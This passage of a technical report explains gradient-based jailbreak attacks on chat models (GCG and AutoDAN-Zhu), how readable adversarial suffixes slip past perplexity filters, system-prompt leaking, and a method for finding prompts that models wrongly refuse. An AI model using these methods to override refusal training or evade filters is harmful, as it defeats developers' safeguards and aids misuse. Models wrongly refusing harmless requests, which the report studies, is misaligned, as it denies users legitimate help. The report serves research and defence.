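# Readable jailbreak prompts generated by gradient-based optimisation

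## Jailbreaks, token gradients and perplexity

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do something its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand, through trial and error. In 2023 researchers showed that a program could also generate them. The program estimates how each small change to a text would affect the model's reply, keeps a change that helps, and repeats this many times. The estimates come from gradients, which developers also compute when they train a neural network. The resulting texts worked, but they looked like random typing, and a simple statistical test could distinguish them from ordinary messages. Later research has tried to find jailbreaks that read like ordinary language.

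Readable jailbreak prompts interest red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. They also worry defenders, because a filter designed to catch gibberish will let a readable sentence through.

### Models that refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot composes a reply by choosing one token from this distribution, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, so a model can score any text, including text it didn't write. Attackers use this to score the reply they want, and defenders use it to score incoming prompts.

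Training on internet text alone does not teach a model to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Developers therefore train it further to decline certain requests, usually with an apology and a sentence about what it cannot do. In this report, an "aligned model" is one that has had this further training, refuses harmful requests and follows its developer's rules. "Aligned" has wider meanings elsewhere in AI research.

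Refusal training leaves gaps, and ChatGPT users soon found some. Their best-known jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", in which they asked the chatbot to play a character with no restrictions. Anyone could copy a DAN prompt from a website and paste it in.

How an attacker can search for new jailbreaks depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send text and read the output, like any user of a commercial chatbot. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, add a gray-box setting, in which the attacker lacks the model's parameters and key parts of the defence. They also point out that someone with an open model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a jailbreak prompt.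 For a malicious user, then, a gradient attack on an open model is mostly useful if the prompt transfers, meaning it also works on a closed model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

### How GCG searches

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack on which most of this research builds. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the search can change.

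For example, suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to write poems about boats. The request is "Write a poem about a boat", and the suffix begins as a row of placeholder tokens.

The search needs a numerical score to improve. Zou and colleagues rewarded a compliant opening, in this case "Sure, here is a poem about a boat", on the assumption that a reply that starts this way will most likely go on to contain a poem. Scoring only whether the chatbot wrote the poem would give the search no direction, because almost every suffix fails. They considered rewarding one specific full answer but decided against it, because many different poems would count as success and a fixed answer would tie the suffix to a single request.

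The target opening repeats the request because a suffix could elicit just "Sure" by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. Even the longer target does not always prevent this. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a GCG suffix that made two Qwen2.5 models comply, but their replies were about Marvel characters and fitness tips.

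The attack objective is then a loss, a quantity that the search tries to make small. Write q for the request, s for the suffix and y₁ … y_M for the tokens of the desired opening:

L(s) = − Σ log p(y_m | q, s, y₁ … y_{m−1}), summed over m = 1 … M

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model opens its reply with exactly the target words. It is about 6.9 when that probability is one in a thousand and about 0.7 when it is one half.

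Lowering the loss means replacing tokens in the suffix. A ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 30,000 entries allow about 300,000 single swaps, each of which would take a separate run of the model to test. GCG gets rough estimates for all of them from one gradient calculation. This is possible because the model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else. The model converts this list into an embedding, the vector of numbers on which its layers operate, by arithmetic that would also work on a list containing 0.9 and 0.1. The loss therefore has a slope with respect to every entry in the list, even though a real prompt can't contain a fraction of a token. The gradient is the collection of these slopes.

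Write g(v) for the slope at vocabulary entry v. Replacing the current token a with v takes the entry for a from 1 down to 0 and the entry for v from 0 up to 1. The estimated effect is therefore

change in loss ≈ g(v) − g(a)

If the slope for "sail" is −0.7 and the slope for the current token is 0.2, replacing the current token with "sail" should lower the loss by an estimated 0.9. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the same expression with the sign reversed, as a predicted decrease.

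The estimate is crude because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny movement, whereas a swap jumps from one word to another, and the slope can change in between. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements for each position. It randomly samples swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the true loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It then computes new gradients and repeats the process. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction that takes little compute, made from one of the model's internal layers, but still runs the model on candidate suffixes to get their true loss.

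GCG searches for a universal prompt, a single suffix meant to work with many different requests, by lowering the sum of the losses for several requests. Zou and colleagues found that it helps to start with one request and add the next only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. They also summed losses across several models, hoping for better transfer.

### What came before, and what GCG achieved

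Most of these parts already existed. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same sequence of gradient shortlist and exact test to find out what knowledge a model contained. GBDA (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021, *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*) targets text classifiers by optimising a probability distribution over tokens and then drawing texts from it. PEZ (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023, *Hard Prompts Made Easy*) adjusts continuous vectors while repeatedly snapping them to the nearest real tokens. Its prompts for image generators mixed real words with gibberish. ARCA (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023, *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*) changes the prompt and the model's output together, one token at a time, to find pairs that reveal a fault.

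GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in that AutoPrompt picks a position in the suffix before looking for the best token to put there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of exact tests per round, optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests, and tried it on 100 others. The targets were Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

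| Method | Success on Vicuna 7B | Success on Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 98% | 84% |

On the weaker model the detail made no difference. On Llama 2 it more than doubled the success rate.

Adversarial suffixes drew public attention because they transferred between models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models, then sent them to commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests without a suffix and 47.4% with a single suffix. When they tried several suffixes in turn and counted any success, the rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

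These results are from 2023. More recent measurements of plain GCG are lower, though they use other test sets and graders, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. Xiao and colleagues got 43.7% on the same Llama 2 chat model and 44.8% when they transferred the suffixes to one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, compared with 5.8% on Google's small open model Gemma 7B. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) reports 28% on a system built on Llama 3 8B. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that success falls as models get larger, and that graders that check only a reply's opening words substantially overstate it. GCG is a weaker attack than early reports suggested, but it is still good enough that researchers use it as the standard baseline.

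### Why the suffix is gibberish

The suffix appears in the loss formula only as a condition, to the right of the bar, and no term measures the probability of the suffix itself. The loss therefore doesn't penalise a swap for breaking a grammatical phrase or reward one for repairing it.

There are also far more gibberish strings than readable ones. Even on the generous assumption that 100 of the 30,000 vocabulary entries would continue a sentence sensibly at every position, only about one ten-token string in six trillion trillion is readable. A search that isn't steered towards readable strings will almost never find one.

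Harmless examples show that nonsense text can steer a model precisely. Shin and colleagues used AutoPrompt to get RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The best string to insert between the review and the blank was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which includes two words from film criticism. With this string, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a natural, human-written phrase.

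In another case, *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) used GCG to search for text that would make a given continuation likely. One continuation, from a children's story, was "help him. Suddenly, he heard a voice". Its loss was 11.55 after the story's own preceding lines, in which a boy stares at the earth and hopes for help, and 10.11 after a GCG-generated string containing the fragment "cake.vel near pftautautue". The lower loss means that the model assigned the continuation a higher probability after the nonsense string than after the original text.

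The obvious way to make optimised prompts readable is to add a second term to the loss that rewards text resembling natural language. This requires a measure of that resemblance, and both attackers and defenders settled on perplexity.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ), summed over i = 1 … n

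Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

If a model assigns a probability of 1/10 to each of the four tokens in a text, the average negative logarithm is log 10 and the perplexity is 10. If one token is then replaced with another that has a probability of 1/10,000, and the other three probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 10^1.75, or about 56, which is more than five times as high.

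In a text of forty tokens, with the other thirty-nine still at a probability of 1/10, the same token raises the perplexity only from 10 to about 12. Dividing by n causes this dilution, but a filter needs the division because the score would otherwise grow with every token, and a long plain message would score higher than a short garbled one. Jain and colleagues print one formula for the logarithm of perplexity without the 1/n, though the formula for their filter includes it.

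Text with low perplexity is predictable, but not necessarily sensible or harmless. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60, and "This film is bad", which means the opposite, has 237.38. "This film is goodd", with a typo that any reader would understand, has 1,044.97.

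Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attack designers usually compute it with the model under attack, while defence designers tend to use one separate model throughout. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that values from different language models are not comparable. Two papers that both report a perplexity of 50 may therefore be describing quite different texts.

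### Filters that look for surprise

A perplexity filter flags incoming prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested this in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, within weeks of GCG's release. They ran the published GCG code on Vicuna to make about 1,400 attack prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% of the prompts scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except a group that still contained the row of exclamation marks the search starts from.

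A perplexity threshold can also flag harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some scored ten times higher than the attacks. Code snippets, mathematical expressions, misspellings, foreign words and very short messages all scored high. The best single threshold they found was 997, which the harmless film example with the typo would have exceeded.

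Considering length as well as perplexity helped separate GCG prompts from ordinary ones. A GCG prompt is fairly long because it contains a whole request plus a suffix, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with enormous perplexity were only a few words. A small classifier using only perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. It missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks, which were in fluent English and had perplexity and length similar to those of ordinary prompts.

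Jain and colleagues instead set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a list of plainly worded harmful requests with no suffix attached. By design, their filter lets all of those requests through. The model's own refusal training is meant to catch them, so the filter only has to catch the suffix that would disable that training. Across the five open models they tried, at most 1% of GCG prompts got past the filter.

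They also tested a windowed version, which addresses the dilution problem. It cuts the prompt into short consecutive chunks, measures the perplexity of each, and flags the prompt if any chunk exceeds the limit. For example, if a request has eighty tokens with probability 1/10 each, followed by twenty gibberish tokens with probability 1/10,000 each, the perplexity of the whole is about 40, which is unremarkable, but a chunk entirely inside the gibberish has a perplexity of 10,000. The method in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* tries to identify the individual tokens that belong to the attack.

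The whole-prompt filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions from a standard test set, and the windowed filter about 9%, with rates of around 15% for two of the models. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to reject outright and suggested sending flagged prompts for further checks.

A filter that attackers know about is a different test from one that takes them by surprise. So Jain and colleagues played the attacker and added a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

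L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

L_target is the original loss, L_ppl penalises high perplexity, and α sets the balance between them. The search could not do well on both terms. With a small α, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack worked about as often as sending the request with no suffix. Changing the suffix length helped somewhat, but even the best variant passed the windowed filter only 32% of the time. In computer vision, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, researchers would have expected an optimiser to solve such a combined objective quickly.

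This failure could mean that texts that are both fluent and effective hardly exist, in which case filters have a lasting advantage. It could also mean that such texts exist but GCG, which swaps single tokens in a string of fixed length, is a poor tool for finding them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Jain and colleagues said that their filter held against the optimisers available at the time, and left open whether stronger ones would come. The hand-written jailbreaks were already evidence for the second explanation, since they were fluent and they worked.

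### The hope of 2023 and the two AutoDANs

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *AutoDAN* that it was too optimistic to expect perplexity filters and blocklists to stop jailbreaks between them, although this had seemed plausible for a few months. A program could generate unlimited GCG suffixes, but a filter would catch them because they were gibberish. Hand-written jailbreaks got past the filter, but people had to invent each one and tended to post the good ones online, where a company could collect them and add them to a blocklist. Neither defence stops a readable prompt that a program has just written. Alon and Kamfonas had already acknowledged that their proposal would not be relevant to attacks whose perplexity matched that of human text.

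Two groups built automatic attacks of that kind in 2023, and both called their method AutoDAN, after the DAN prompts. This report uses the first authors' surnames to distinguish the two methods.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AutoDAN-Liu, a genetic algorithm (a search that imitates natural selection) that does not use gradients. It starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote, and a language model produces many rewordings of it. The algorithm scores each version by the probability of a compliant opening, the same quantity that GCG increases. It keeps the high-scoring versions, swaps sentences between them, and replaces words with near-synonyms that tend to appear in successful versions. The text stays readable because the original was readable and every change is a rewording or a swap of whole words or sentences.

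Liu and colleagues regarded gibberish as an inherent drawback of gradient search over tokens, so they dropped gradients. Their evidence did not support so broad a conclusion. GCG's loss has no term for fluency, so any search method that used it would produce gibberish. Two years earlier, Guo and colleagues had added a fluency term to a gradient attack and produced fairly natural text. Their task was easier, though, because they were altering an existing passage to fool a classifier, and most of the fluency came from that passage. Jones and colleagues could also include perplexity in ARCA's objective, but according to Zhu and colleagues, the readable prompts it produced were at most three tokens long, too short to jailbreak a model.

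AutoDAN-Zhu uses gradients to write a suffix from scratch, one token at a time from left to right. It chooses each token based on both readability and the attack objective.

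## Choosing one readable token at a time: the AutoDAN algorithm

Zhu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Adobe presented an early version of AutoDAN-Zhu at a workshop in 2023 and the full paper in 2024 at COLM, a conference on language modelling. Like GCG, the algorithm rewards tokens that make the model more likely to begin its reply compliantly, and it uses gradients to shortlist candidates before testing them exactly. It also considers readability in both steps.

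### Why a perplexity penalty was not enough

When Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG, the suffixes were either easy to detect or of little use as jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues think this is partly because changing an early word in a sentence can alter the meaning of everything after it, whereas changing one pixel in a picture has little effect on how the rest looks.

The same effect appears in the perplexity formula, because each token has its own term and is also part of the context in every later term. In a twenty-token suffix, replacing the last token changes one term, while replacing the first changes all twenty. If the suffix already read well, its later tokens fit the original first token, so most replacements will make several of them less likely.

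Swapping one token at a time may not lead to a better phrase, even when one exists. Suppose a suffix contains "an old boat", and "a new boat" would work better for the attack. Replacing "an" first gives "a old boat", and replacing "old" first gives "an new boat". Both are less fluent than the original, so the perplexity penalty counts against the first swap.

A fixed-length search also requires choosing a good suffix length in advance. In the penalised runs by Jain and colleagues, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 34% for five tokens and 32% for twenty.

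The penalty can also come too late. Zhu and colleagues compared their algorithm with a penalised GCG that builds its shortlist from the gradient alone and uses perplexity only in the exact test. If 100 of 30,000 vocabulary entries would continue a sentence sensibly, a shortlist that ignores readability will contain about one sensible entry in every 300, so the exact test may have none to choose from.

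None of this rules out penalties. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) combines a fluency penalty with token swapping to find readable texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. Its method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, extends GCG by keeping a population of prompts under many penalty strengths, whereas Jain and colleagues' search used one prompt and one strength. Interpretability researchers still work with this method. *ADAPT* (2026) describes the same trade-off between fluency and activation, and a variant in which a large language model periodically writes new versions of the current prompts. Activating a feature is a different task from overriding refusal training, so the results don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a penalty can work better with a more elaborate search than it did in the 2023 experiment.

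### Two objectives for each token

AutoDAN-Zhu avoids the problem of changing early words by only adding tokens at the end, so each new token adds one term to the perplexity formula and leaves the existing terms unchanged.

Take the chatbot that refuses to write poems about boats. Write q for the request, s for the suffix so far, x for a candidate next token and y for the target opening, "Sure, here is a poem about a boat". The attack objective is

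p(y | q, s, x)

which is the probability that the reply opens with the target if the prompt ends right after x. The readability objective is

p(x | q, s)

which is the probability that the model assigns to x as the next token of the text so far. Both numbers come from the model under attack.

The attack objective treats each new token as the end of the prompt, so every partial suffix is a candidate jailbreak. A single run produces many candidates, and Zhu and colleagues kept the one that worked on the most training requests.

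The readability objective measures how predictable the next token is, with the request as context. A suffix such as "in the form of a letter" scores well because it continues "Write a poem about a boat" naturally, although it isn't a sentence by itself. The objective doesn't test whether the text makes sense or has a purpose, so the algorithm relies on predictable text usually being readable.

### The shortlist and the exact test

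The search puts a random token in the new position and then looks for a better one. Readability is cheap to check, because one run of the model gives the probability of every vocabulary entry as the next token. The attack objective would need a separate run for each entry, so AutoDAN-Zhu estimates it with a gradient, as GCG does. Each vocabulary entry v gets the score

shortlist score(v) = w₁ · [slope of log p(y | q, s, x) at entry v] + log p(v | q, s)

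The slope comes from GCG's one-hot calculation and estimates how much the log-probability of the compliant opening would rise if v replaced the current token. The weight w₁ sets how much this estimate counts relative to readability, and the highest-scoring tokens form the shortlist.

The paper gives the first term two different signs. The equation in its text adds the gradient, as above, while its pseudocode subtracts it. Taken literally, the pseudocode would shortlist the tokens that seem most likely to prevent a compliant reply. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) supports the equation. It writes the score as the log-probability of the token minus the gradient of the loss. In a jailbreak, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target, so the two minus signs cancel.

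Zhu and colleagues illustrate why the shortlist needs both terms. With only the attack term, nearly all the top candidates were unreadable, while the readability term alone favoured natural continuations that hardly helped the attack.

The model then runs on every shortlisted token, which gives exact values in place of the gradient's estimate:

final score(x) = w₂ · log p(y | q, s, x) + log p(x | q, s)

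This step has its own weight, w₂, because slopes and log-probabilities are on different scales. The algorithm draws a token at random, favouring higher scores, much as a chatbot draws its next word, so two runs on the same request can produce quite different prompts.

When w₂ is 1 and the draw follows the scores without further adjustment, the chance of drawing x is proportional to p(x | q, s) · p(y | q, s, x). By Bayes' rule, this chance is the probability of x as the next token given that the reply will begin with the target opening. In effect, the algorithm samples words that would plausibly stand between this request and a compliant answer. A larger w₂ favours words that make the opening likely, even if they are less natural.

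Zhu and colleagues also removed each objective in turn. Without the attack objective in either the shortlist or the exact test, success fell to almost zero. Without the readability objective in the shortlist, perplexity rose above 100, even though the exact test still included it. This supports their view that penalised GCG accounts for readability too late.

### A balance that adapts to entropy

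The number of tokens that could naturally come next varies with the position in a sentence. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, many words could follow "by", but the only natural token after "by inject" is "ing". Entropy is high when the probability is divided among many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it.

An attack should influence token choice most where entropy is high, because an unusual token there does little harm to readability. AutoDAN-Zhu does this without a special rule because it adds the attack term to each candidate token's log-probability.

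Suppose the boat suffix has reached "in the form of a". The model gives "letter" a probability of 0.30 and "song" 0.20, but "song" would help the attack more, by a weighted bonus of 2. At another point the suffix reads "told by the keeper of a light". The model gives "house" a probability of 0.97 and "bulb" 0.01, and "bulb" has the bonus of 2.

| Suffix so far | Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Attack bonus | Total |
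|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the form of a" | letter | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 |
| "in the form of a" | song | 0.20 | −1.61 | 2 | 0.39 |
| "told by the keeper of a light" | house | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| "told by the keeper of a light" | bulb | 0.01 | −4.61 | 2 | −2.61 |

Adding the same bonus of 2 on the logarithmic scale multiplies each token's weight by e², or about 7.4. That puts "song" ahead of "letter", which was 1.5 times as likely, but leaves "bulb" far behind "house", which was 97 times as likely. If no other token has a bonus, the chance of drawing "song" rises from 20% to about 65%, and the chance of drawing "bulb" rises from 1% to about 7%.

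Zhu and colleagues show the same pattern in a real run. Adding the attack term replaced four of the five top candidates at a position with many readable options, but only one at a position with few.

They compare this with a method for marking machine-written text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and adds a constant to the scores of the green tokens before the model picks its next token. When many tokens would fit, the constant makes the model more likely to pick a green one, but when only one fits, the model picks it whichever list it is on. AutoDAN-Zhu instead gives each token its own bonus, based on how much that token helps the attack.

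A bonus above about 4.6 would overcome this protection and put even "bulb" ahead of "house". Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that very large values of w₂ made the prompts unreadable, while very small values left them ineffective.

### From one token to a whole prompt

The gradient describes the effect of small changes around the token currently in the position, so the shortlist depends partly on the random token the search started with. The algorithm therefore repeats the shortlist and the exact test with the newly drawn token in place. It stops when the highest-scoring candidate has already come up at that position. Then it fixes the drawn token, puts a random token in the next position and begins again. In the experiments, each token took about four rounds, regardless of the suffix's length.

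Zhu and colleagues argue that the rounds must eventually end. They always add the current token to the new shortlist, so they reason that the best score can't fall from one round to the next. It also can't keep rising forever, because the vocabulary is finite.

This argument has a gap. The pseudocode carries the randomly drawn token into the next round, even if another token scored higher. The previous winner can then drop off the shortlist, and the top score can fall. The loop still ends because each round that doesn't stop it adds a new token to the list of past winners, and the vocabulary is finite. In the worst case there are as many rounds as vocabulary entries.

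Convergence here means only that the search for one token has finished. It doesn't guarantee that the token was the best available or that the finished suffix will work. The algorithm also can't go back and change an early word that leaves no good way to continue the sentence. Williams and colleagues, who used AutoDAN-Zhu for another task, reduced this risk with beam search, which develops several partial prompts side by side.

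The search may add "house" after "light" as two tokens, while the model's software would treat the typed word "lighthouse" as one. The model would then receive a different input from the one the search scored. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by storing the suffix as plain text and splitting it into tokens again after each addition.

To produce a universal suffix, the algorithm averages the log-probabilities of the target openings over several requests. It optimises for all the requests from the first token, which takes longer than adding them gradually, as GCG does. On a single request, the two attacks took a similar time to reach their best results. AutoDAN's suffixes could exceed 200 tokens, though success usually peaked within 50.

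An attacker can also put the generated text before the request, or write some words by hand and use the search to generate text around them. In one example, Zhu and colleagues supplied a role for the chatbot to play, and the generated text addressed that character by name.

### A test on harmless image prompts

Unlike GCG, AutoDAN-Zhu writes from left to right and rewards readable tokens, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference makes the text readable. Williams and colleagues provide evidence on this from a harmless task, recovering the prompt used to generate a picture. They used 100 prompts written for an image generator. Each method searched for text that closely matched the picture according to CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

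In one comparison, AutoDAN-Zhu ran once with a readability term based on GPT-2 and once with every token treated as equally likely. For a picture of a friendly goblin covered in moss, the prompt written with the term began "character from Magic Treefolk depicting Green Elf head with smile". The prompt written without it began "animated jester troll grass wordpress goblin frightening branch artwork today". Both runs wrote from left to right, so writing in that order isn't enough to produce readable text.

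The version with the readability term had one of the best match scores among the search methods, as measured by CLIP, and the version without it had the worst. The term may help because the search can't revise its early words, so it benefits from being steered toward sensible text.

However, an ordinary image-captioning model, which did no search, recovered the prompts better than AutoDAN-Zhu did by optimising for CLIP. On a scale where higher numbers mean closer in meaning to the original prompt, the captioning model scored 0.397 and AutoDAN-Zhu with the readability term scored 0.355. High scores on the quantity a search optimises don't guarantee success at the underlying task, and the same caution applies to a jailbreak search that rewards a compliant opening.

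### Getting past a perplexity filter

For their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the collection Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. They optimised universal suffixes on the first 25 and tested them on the other 25, with five independent runs per method. They mainly attacked Vicuna 7B, but also Guanaco 7B, another open chatbot, and Pythia 12B, an open model that complied with most of the requests even without a suffix.

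Their filter used the larger Vicuna 13B to compute the perplexity of the suffix alone, so a plainly worded request couldn't lower the score of a gibberish suffix. To choose a threshold, they collected more than 20,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They set it at 884, a strict limit that flagged 10% of these normal prompts.

The table gives success on the 25 test requests, averaged over the five runs.

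| Model | Attack | Success without filter | Success with filter | Suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | No suffix | 4.0% | 4.0% | – |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 287,884 |
| Vicuna 7B | Penalised GCG | 86.9% | 21.1% | 1,143 |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN-Zhu | 88.0% | 88.0% | 12 |
| Guanaco 7B | No suffix | 28.0% | 28.0% | – |
| Guanaco 7B | GCG | 96.0% | 0% | 615,979 |
| Guanaco 7B | Penalised GCG | 87.2% | 69.6% | 287 |
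| Guanaco 7B | AutoDAN-Zhu | 89.3% | 89.3% | 42 |
| Pythia 12B | No suffix | 84.0% | 84.0% | – |
| Pythia 12B | GCG | 100% | 0% | 8,603 |
| Pythia 12B | Penalised GCG | 94.0% | 78.7% | 484 |
| Pythia 12B | AutoDAN-Zhu | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63 |

Without a filter, plain GCG was the strongest attack on all three models. On Vicuna, the readability requirement lowered AutoDAN-Zhu's success rate by about eight percentage points relative to GCG. The filter stopped every GCG suffix and none of AutoDAN-Zhu's, which made AutoDAN-Zhu the stronger attack.

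Penalised GCG did much better against the filter on Guanaco and Pythia than on Vicuna, probably because those two models were easier to jailbreak, so the search could put more weight on fluency. The Pythia results provide little evidence about jailbreaking, since requests with no suffix already succeeded 84% of the time.

A different threshold would not have made the filter effective. The median perplexity of the normal user prompts was 126, about ten times that of AutoDAN-Zhu's suffixes on Vicuna. To push the attack's success below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of normal prompts. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because a suffix follows a request that makes it easier to predict, whereas a normal prompt has to be predicted from its first word, but the gap is too wide for this to change the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues did not test a filter that also flags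 unusually predictable text.

The success rates come from a simple grader that counted a reply as a success unless it began with one of a set of stock refusal phrases. Two of the authors labelled 600 replies from three models by hand and found that the grader overstated success on Vicuna by about ten percentage points. An error of that size can hardly explain the difference between 0% and 88%. Other groups have since measured AutoDAN-Zhu with other graders and test sets and got conflicting figures.

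The experiment also shows that a gradient search can find texts that are both fluent and effective against Vicuna 7B, a model that the filter used by Jain and colleagues had protected from GCG. Their earlier experiment had left this open. In 2023, the obstacle was the search method, at least for models with refusal training as light as Vicuna's.

### Learning from a single request

A universal suffix is more useful to an attacker if it takes few examples to make. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with one training request instead of 25, then tested each suffix on 25 requests not used in the search. The rates below are without the filter.

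| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.0% | 57.6% | 88.7% |
| Penalised GCG | 34.4% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 77.6% | 69.3% | 82.0% |

All three methods reached a 100% success rate on the request used for training. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell by more than half when the request changed, while AutoDAN-Zhu's fell by less than a quarter. Zhu and colleagues concluded that readable suffixes are more likely to carry over to new requests when training data is limited.

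The results on the other models support this less clearly. Penalised GCG did marginally better than AutoDAN-Zhu on Guanaco, and plain GCG did better on Pythia. Both AutoDAN-Zhu and penalised GCG fell below the 84% that plain requests had achieved on Pythia in the main experiment. With the filter on, AutoDAN-Zhu led on all three models.

A plausible explanation for the Vicuna result is that gibberish can exploit the exact tokens of one request, whereas a readable phrase such as "in the form of a letter" makes sense after many requests. AutoDAN-Zhu's prompts also resembled known jailbreak tricks written by humans and sometimes worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights the attackers did not have.

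### Changing the target

The algorithm's target does not have to be the start of a harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues showed this with prompt leaking, in which an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Companies sometimes regard these instructions as a trade secret.

To test whether AutoDAN could make a model leak its system prompt, the researchers took system prompts that users had written for tasks such as translation and put an instruction in front telling the model never to share them. The attack had no request to extend, so the algorithm wrote the whole message. Its target output was the first 16 tokens of the system prompt. The researchers trained on 25 system prompts, tested on 25 others, and counted a leak as successful if the reply's overlap with the true text exceeded a set level.

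Vicuna 7B leaked its system prompt 95.6% of the time, and Vicuna 13B 77.8%. By comparison, a one-line request for the previous instructions worked 2% of the time on each model.

The comparison and the target may both make the attack look stronger than it is. The attack was compared with a single plain sentence, which is a weak baseline because people had already written more effective prompts for this purpose. The two system prompts printed in the paper begin with the same sentence, the one that forbids sharing. If the others do too, the algorithm had nearly the same 16-token target in every case, and the test prompts began the same way. Two of the three generated messages printed in the paper contain "here", the first word of that sentence. A real attacker wouldn't know how a secret system prompt begins, so these rates may not apply to one that begins differently.

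A second use turns the attack around and looks for harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, give "how to kill a mosquito" as an example of a question that sounds worse than it is. To find more, they replaced the compliant opening with a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that." With q now standing for the whole prompt, c for a short description of the situation and r for the refusal, the search maximises

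log p(q | c) + β · log p(r | q)

The first term rewards a prompt that a user might naturally write in that situation, and the second rewards one that the model refuses. The weight β balances the two terms, as w₂ does in the jailbreak version.

The models that An and colleagues studied tended to refuse harmless requests with less confidence than harmful ones, so too strong a reward for refusal would produce harmful requests. To avoid this, the researchers kept the refusal probability from climbing too high. They also had to start with a small β and increase it over the first tokens. This is probably because entropy is highest at the start of a prompt, where there are the most alternatives for each word. An attack term at full strength therefore has its greatest influence there and can pull the whole prompt towards a harmful subject.

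The search still produced some incoherent or harmful prompts, which the researchers removed using a language model and their own labelling. The final dataset has 3,260 prompts, of which they judged 2,069 harmless and 1,191 controversial.

### The weakness on Llama 2

Zhu and colleagues reported in an appendix that AutoDAN-Zhu worked far less well on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had stronger refusal training than the models in the main experiment. They optimised each suffix on one request, tested it on 25 others and used GPT-4 as the grader.

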